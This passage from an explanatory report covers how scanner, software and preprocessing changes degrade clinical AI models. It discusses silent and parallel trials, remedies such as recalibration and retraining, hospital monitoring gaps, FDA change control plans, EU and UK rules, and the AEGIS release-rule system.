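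Diagnoses can show which version is better. In this invented continuation of the example, 100 of the 2,000 patients have the disease.

| | Flagged by both | Only by the old version | Only by the new version | By neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 90 | 30 | 1,680 | 2,000 |
| With the disease | 72 | 12 | 3 | 13 | 100 |

The old version catches 84 of the 100 diseased patients and the new one catches 75. The new version also flags 51 fewer healthy patients. The hospital can measure these differences with diagnoses for only the 120 cases in the two middle columns. Estimating each version's sensitivity is harder, because it requires knowing how many diseased patients both versions missed. A random sample of 200 from the 1,680 unflagged cases would contain only one or two such patients.

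Fewer detections and fewer false alarms together suggest that the new preprocessing has simply lowered the scores. The hospital can check by lowering the new version's threshold until it flags 290 cases, as many as the old version does. If the two versions then disagree on only a handful of cases, the ranking is largely unchanged and a new threshold is enough. If they still disagree on 100, the new preprocessing has changed how patients are ranked, which a new threshold cannot fix.

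Testing the same patients twice also reduces the number of patients needed. If results for diseased patients disagree as often as in the table, about 130 diseased patients give an 80% chance of detecting the loss of sensitivity. Two separate groups would need about 310 each. Collecting 130 can still be slow. The Michigan trial, which recorded 188 infections in a year, would have needed about eight months.

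If clinicians already use the old version, they will investigate the patients it flags and find disease in some of them, while patients flagged only by the new version may never be tested. The old version will then seem more accurate than it is. One remedy is to have experts review cases flagged by only one version, all in the same way and without knowing which version flagged them.

### Repair, recalibration or retraining

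| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The input fields are wrong although the raw data are right | Repair the preprocessing and run the comparison again |
| The fields are right and the ranking holds, but probabilities or the share flagged have shifted | Recalibrate |
| The fields are right but the ranking is worse, and a model fitted to the new data ranks the same test cases better | Retrain |
| The fields are right but the ranking is worse, and a model fitted to the new data does no better | Recover the lost information, or stop using the model for these patients |

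The table also lists the remedies roughly in order of increasing effort. A team can test many repairs without any diagnoses, by checking that the same patient produces the same fields. Recalibration usually needs some diagnoses, although Unsupervised Prediction Alignment can work without them when prevalence is stable. Retraining needs many, and the earlier evidence of accuracy does not cover the retrained model. The Toronto team had also used the first trial's patients for training, so it needed a second trial with new patients to test the result. A retrained model may need regulatory permission as well.

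Re-saving the Toronto images as JPEGs may have removed detail that a model trained on PNGs could have used. It was still a sensible first fix, because it took one extra step and gave the team a working model to compare others with. If the hospital later collects enough PNG images, the team can train a model on them and test whether it is more accurate than the one that uses JPEGs.

Clinicians' responses to a model can make it seem to need retraining when it doesn't. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes work by Kim and colleagues in which successful models seemed to get worse because treatment had prevented the outcomes they predicted. A model retrained on such records could learn that its highest-risk patients are safe. A fully silent trial avoids this problem because nobody acts on the model's output.

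Whatever remedy the hospital chooses, it should release the model and the preprocessing together and, if necessary, withdraw them together. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends this because an older model may depend on older transformations. It also recommends sharing code between training and live use, so that both apply exactly the same steps. Sharing code would have removed Michigan's conflicting location codes, but it would not have prevented the Toronto model's failure, which happened because the input files were different even though the processing steps were the same.

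### How often trials test the data route

Few published trials have isolated preprocessing in this way. The Toronto study changed the image files but kept the original model, and the Michigan study compared two data routes under one model. Each covered one model at one hospital, and neither was designed to test a planned preprocessing change before it went live, which is the test a hospital would most often need.

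It is hard to tell from reviews how many other trials check their data pipelines. El Arab and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2026 and name four that used silent running, shadow mode or a staged introduction, including the Toronto trial. In another of the four, Schinkel and colleagues (2023) followed a model in real time with its outputs hidden, found stable performance, and used the results to judge whether the model needed recalibration. El Arab and colleagues did not count pipeline checks, so their review cannot show whether researchers often skip these checks or do them without reporting them.

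Reusable software may make such checks more routine. Campanella and colleagues' system records which cases it found, which it submitted and which failed, so a hospital can reconstruct what happened to a slide. Their paper mainly shows that the software can run at different institutions, and they state that it does not establish a model's safety or clinical benefit.

### What silence leaves out

A silent trial cannot show what clinicians would do with the model's output. Even a repaired model may not help if its warnings arrive after the doctor has decided, or if nurses ignore them. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters to patients. In Toronto the outcome was surgery, which also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes, so the model may partly predict local habits.

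Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their protocol to study how clinicians respond to a model's predictions without affecting care. Medical trainees who are not responsible for the patients while taking part go to the bedside, scan a code and record their own estimate of the risk. They then see the model's prediction and give a second estimate. The difference between the two estimates measures how far the prediction changes their judgement, but not whether they would change the treatment. The paper describes the method and reports no trial results.

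Small numbers of cases are often the more immediate limit. In the second Toronto trial, the image-only model had a sensitivity of 99%, missing one obstructed entry. If that counts as missing one of the 28 affected children, sensitivity is 27 of 28, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to nearly 100%. A trial of this size could easily fail to detect a preprocessing change that made the model miss an additional one in ten obstructions.

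### Warnings that nobody sees

The ethical objection to a silent trial is that the model may correctly identify a patient in danger while the treating doctor is not told. The usual answer is that nobody yet knows whether the warnings are right. The first Toronto trial supports that answer, since doctors would have seen false warnings for all 387 unobstructed kidneys if the model's output had been visible.

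The case for keeping a trial silent weakens as evidence accumulates. *Transforming sepsis management*, an article on AI for detecting and treating sepsis, points out that silent running complicates informed consent and equipoise (genuine uncertainty about whether patients are better off with or without an intervention). After six months of accurate sepsis warnings, that uncertainty may no longer exist. A silent trial should therefore have planned dates for reviewing the results and a rule for ending the silent period.

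Families may also want the information the trial withholds. Of 44 patients and families who answered the Toronto team's questionnaire, 34 said knowing whether the child would need surgery mattered most to them, and 68% supported the use of AI in their care. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the ethics board must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device. The guide also calls for tests on difficult inputs, such as images with severe metal artefacts, before clinicians see the output.

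A parallel run poses a smaller problem if the old version is already in use and still works, because patients continue to get its warnings. The trial then hides only the warnings for patients flagged by the new version alone. In the example, these are 30 of the 2,000 patients, three of whom are ill. A clinician outside the treating team could review these cases within a day and alert the team if the patient's record shows an urgent problem. The trial would no longer be silent for those few patients, so the researchers should analyse them separately. If the old version is known to be faulty, for instance because a laboratory has changed its units, the hospital should hide both outputs until the repair has passed testing.

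## Experience in clinical use and the rules for changing a system

Once a model leaves its silent trial, its mistakes can affect care, but researchers know little about how models perform after that point. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) examined every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025 and found that only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Evidence about changed inputs in live use comes mostly from single cases and interviews.

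### The Michigan sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert because it was raising false alarms. The alert came from Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, and was separate from Michigan's own infection model. The cause was a change in the patients, not a new device. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the COVID-19 pandemic changed who was in the hospital, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

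For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 inpatients have sepsis, and 40 of these and 60 of the others have a fever. A patient with a fever then has a 40% chance of sepsis. If a virus gives a fever to another 200 patients without sepsis, the chance falls to 13%.

These patients' data would have passed a data-quality gate, since their temperatures were real and arrived in the right field. A shift detector might have raised an alarm, as the one in Toronto did for the same month, but it could not have shown whether the sepsis alert still worked. In Michigan, a committee with the authority to withdraw the model did so. The letter doesn't report how many false alerts occurred or how many patients were affected, so the case shows that such a failure can happen but not how much harm it does.

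### Why incident reports are scarce

Missed diagnoses are much harder to notice than false alarms, which annoy staff and lead them to complain. Suppose 100 women with cancer go through a screening programme each year, and a new scanner lowers the model's sensitivity from 84% to 74%. The model then misses 26 cancers a year instead of 16, but each of the ten extra misses looks like an ordinary one, so nobody reviewing a single case would suspect the scanner.

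The FDA's incident database, MAUDE, collects reports of individual incidents. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling changes to medical AI, cites a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, in which Babic and colleagues judged the system insufficient for assessing safety and effectiveness. Dataset shift cannot be reported because it doesn't count as an adverse event. The small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that scanner and software changes rarely cause harm. Recall totals, such as the 60 recalled devices in the audit of 950, don't by themselves show how many recalls followed a changed input.

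The best-documented failures of this kind come from research. Rotalinti and colleagues report that De Vries and colleagues found in a retrospective evaluation that the mammography update tripled recalls. No extra patients were therefore actually recalled. The Toronto kidney model failed in a silent trial.

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. One of them, a computer scientist who had worked in a medical institution's IT department, described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months. The problem was noticed only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. This is one person's recollection, and it is not clear whether any AI model used the results, but a model that did would have received bad data throughout that time.

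### Who monitors a model after installation

According to the 2021 letter, a hospital's AI committee and frontline clinicians should watch for new devices and software. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining models, even at large academic hospitals. Some hospitals had dashboards that tracked drift or compared results between groups of patients, but most monitoring was ad hoc. A chief medical informatics officer said that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything, and that the hospital then started with one check a year.

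Nearly all the interviewees knew that models get worse over time, but they tended to think that monitoring was someone else's job.

| Group | Why interviewees doubted it could do the monitoring |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | They lack the skills to judge clinical use, and one said it was not their role |
| Hospital IT departments | They are busy keeping old software running |
| Clinicians | They lack the time and the knowledge of modelling, and each sees too few similar cases to notice a pattern |

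Staff turnover makes this worse. One informaticist described training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs, taking their knowledge of the models with them.

Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals also benefit from not knowing about failures, because ignorance can protect them from liability. This is plausible, but the interviews show neglect more clearly than they show the reason for it, since a shortage of money and staff would produce much the same pattern. The sample was also small, was recruited partly through personal contacts, and consisted of people who were somewhat involved in academic research. Hospitals without such people may well monitor less.

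One interviewee suggested copying the US rules for hospital laboratories. Those rules require each laboratory to validate tests locally, even those the FDA has approved, and to appoint a director who is responsible for oversight. With a named director for AI, the laboratory, the IT department and the scanner's supplier would at least know whom to tell before they change anything.

That person also needs the authority to act. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a US nonprofit that tests medical devices. He urged hospitals to decide who has this authority before they introduce a tool. The article separates overriding a single result, suspending the tool across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to switch back on. When a data feed has changed, the last decision is probably the hardest, because it requires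 evidence that the repair worked.

### When changed preprocessing changes the device

A hospital that finds a preprocessing fault in a commercial product may not be free to fix it. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The legal definition of a device includes its components and parts, so preprocessing that the manufacturer supplies within the product is part of the device. An upstream scanner is not part of the AI device, although replacing the scanner can cause just as much harm.

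| Change | Does it change the AI device? | What it is likely to require in the US |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's mammography machine gets new image software | No, only the device's input | The hospital checks with the manufacturer that the device supports the new images |
| The manufacturer adds a file-conversion step to the product | Yes | A new submission if the effect could be significant, unless an authorised plan covers it |
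| The manufacturer sets a new threshold for one make of scanner | Yes | The same |
| A hospital writes its own converter for files on their way to the product | Less clear | The manufacturer's agreement, and possibly regulatory advice |

Changing a threshold is technically easy, but Rotalinti and colleagues point out that it can greatly affect performance and therefore safety. For this reason, a hospital cannot simply apply the recalibration methods in earlier sections to a product it has bought.

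A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get permission for specific changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers the three main routes to the US market: 510(k), for devices similar to one already on sale; De Novo, for new types of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for high-risk devices. Its recommendations are not legally binding.

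A predetermined change control plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous edition, divides the protocol under four headings: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

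As an invented example, take a breast-screening product that supports four makes of machine, whose manufacturer wants to add a fifth.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Add machine E, with its own threshold; leave the network unchanged |
| Protocol: data management | Collect images from machine E at three or more hospitals, including at least 94 women with cancer, and keep test cases separate from those used to set the threshold |
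| Protocol: retraining | None |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | Release only if the lower confidence limit for sensitivity is at least 80% and the share of healthy women flagged is no more than 2 percentage points above that on the other machines |
| Protocol: update procedures | Tell hospitals before the release, give it a new version number and keep the old version available |
| Impact assessment | More women can use the product; unnecessary recalls may rise, so monitor the share flagged each week |

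(The figure of 94 comes from the sample-size table in the coverage section, for an expected sensitivity of 90%.)

A plan like this works well for foreseeable changes. It doesn't help if a scanner company releases an unexpected update, or if the new machine fails the test and the network needs retraining, which this plan does not allow. It also binds the manufacturer but not the hospital, so the hospital still has to notice when a new machine arrives.

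### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Afdideh and colleagues explain that the European Union has no equivalent pathway. Medical AI comes under the Medical Devices Regulation, which requires manufacturers to keep collecting and evaluating data after a product goes on sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Under its Article 43(4), changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in advance do not need a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale. But manufacturers must satisfy both laws, and it remains unclear which changes count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment.

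*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes three ways to handle a planned change in the EU: within an approved change-control framework, as a substantial modification with a renewed assessment, or as an update to the technical documentation. The choice depends partly on the purpose of the change. Refitting a model to restore its accuracy after a scanner upgrade carries different risks from refitting it for a new task, even with the same technique and amount of data.

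European hospitals may also find it hard to identify which products contain AI. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, describes a 2026 study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's device database. The researchers found 386 products that used AI, but they could identify only 28 of these from the database itself and had to find the rest through other public sources.

The UK is considering a larger change. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published by the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, on 10 September, sets out recommendations for a new framework, which are not yet law. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports 44 recommendations, including continuous monitoring after approval, power to withdraw approval from products that stop working well, and penalties for developers whose products fall short. New models could also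 start with an "L plate", like learner drivers in Britain, while health professionals try them under close supervision.

The EU thus has binding duties but an unclear route for planned changes, while the UK has a detailed proposal that it has yet to enact. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* contrasts the speed of US updates with the EU's emphasis on documentation and accountability. Fast updates help when a new scanner is already producing bad scores, and documentation helps a hospital find out months later which version analysed a patient's scan. A good plan could provide both. Harvey (2026) argues in *Sharp focus* that the new monitoring duties will benefit patients only if someone funds and enforces them.

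### AEGIS, a set of release rules

Regulators ask manufacturers to control changes but mostly let them set the thresholds. With AEGIS, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm tried to write these decisions as rules that software can apply. Each time new data arrive, the system retrains the model and tests the new version on a fixed "golden" set of patients that it never uses for training. It then checks its rules, strictest first, and makes one of four decisions.

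| Decision on the new version | Main rule in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66 or specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723 |
| Conditional approval | The incoming data have shifted moderately (drift score from 0.30 to 0.70) |
| Approve | The new version passes the other checks |

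A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use does badly on the newest data or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. This alarm is independent of the decision on a new version, so the system can approve the new version while warning about the old one, or reject the new version when the old one is also failing. In the second case the hospital has no safe version to use, and going back to the previous release doesn't solve the problem.

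The drift score comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of 34 inputs, with a correction for the number of tests. It appears to be the share of inputs that differ significantly from the reference data, since 14/34 rounds to a reported score of 0.412.

The first test used intensive-care records and a simple model that detects sepsis. Over six rounds with data from one hospital, the system approved every version of the model. The researchers then introduced problems designed to produce each of the other decisions. Data from a second hospital led to conditional approval, contaminated training data led to clinical review, and 25,000 corrupted records led to rejection with an alarm. Afdideh and colleagues rightly say that this confirms the logic of the rules but doesn't show that they can detect unplanned changes.

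The version sent for clinical review had a sensitivity of 0.702. In the next round, after the researchers had drastically rescaled the inputs of 100 patients, the system raised an alarm about the old version and approved the new one, even though its sensitivity was lower, at 0.697. Without an exception called "gold-standard deferral", the new version would also have gone to clinical review. Relaxing a check may be reasonable when the old version is failing, but the golden set contained none of the rescaled data, so the approval was no evidence that the new version could cope with whatever had set off the alarm.

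A more realistic test used the actual difference between the two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, the drift score exceeded 0.30 every time for the second hospital and never for the first. With 200 patients it detected the second hospital only 11% of the time, and with 100 it never did. An intensive-care unit that admits 50 patients a month would need ten months to collect 500. The score never reached the alarm's threshold of 0.90, so moving to a different hospital would not by itself have set off the alarm through the drift score.

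The second test used 2,601 patients with brain tumours and a model that outlines the tumour core on MRI scans. The researchers scored the model with the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with an expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 1. The data contained real shifts, because some scans were taken before treatment and others after it. The configuration used only approval, rejection and the alarm, which went off whenever the score on the newest batch was lower than in the previous round.

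That rule is too sensitive. The first alarm followed a fall from 0.748 to 0.745. With about 200 scans in each batch and a standard deviation of around 0.3 between scans, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, ten times the fall. The alarm could easily be due to chance, although Afdideh and colleagues present it as a correct detection of a change in the data. The other two alarms also followed falls of less than one standard error.

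The rule for rejection is debatable too. After the system approved a version that scored 0.742 on the golden set, it rejected the next five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723, because each new version had to match the last approved one. Over the same rounds, scores on incoming batches rose from 0.892 to as high as 0.931. Rejection is right if future patients will resemble the golden set, but the system may be rejecting better models if they will resemble the incoming batches. A hospital therefore needs to check from time to time that its golden set still represents its patients.

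AEGIS has not run in a live hospital, and its drift score measures only changes in individual inputs. It would not directly detect a change in what a fever indicates, like the one at Michigan. For now, AEGIS is useful mainly because it makes manufacturers write down their thresholds before they see the results.

### A year of data from American hospitals

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices in clinical use. The United States has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from participating hospitals, publish the analysis in a web tool with dashboards, and test selected devices in its laboratory. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so it has no results yet. According to Health Data Management, ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI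 and has begun to receive reports.

The programme could show how the same product performs at different hospitals, which published studies rarely do. The share of patients flagged will be much easier to compare than sensitivity. If a hospital runs a screening model on 10,000 women in a year and the model flags 10% of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share is only about 0.6 percentage points either way, so a site where the model flags 15% would stand out clearly. But if 1% of the women have cancer, the hospital has only about 100 cases from which to estimate sensitivity, and some missed cancers will not come to light within the year.

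To explain a difference, hospitals would need to record not only performance figures but also the make of each machine, its software version and the date of every change to the data feed. ECRI could then compare hospitals that installed an update with hospitals that did not. If the share flagged rose from 10% to 14% at hospitals with the update and from 10% to 11% at the others over the same months, the update probably accounts for about 3 of the 4 percentage points, provided no other change affected the two groups differently.

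The hospitals that volunteer will probably have better records and more monitoring staff than most. Their results may therefore understate the problems at a small hospital without monitoring, but a large difference even among the volunteers would be strong evidence that a device needs local testing.
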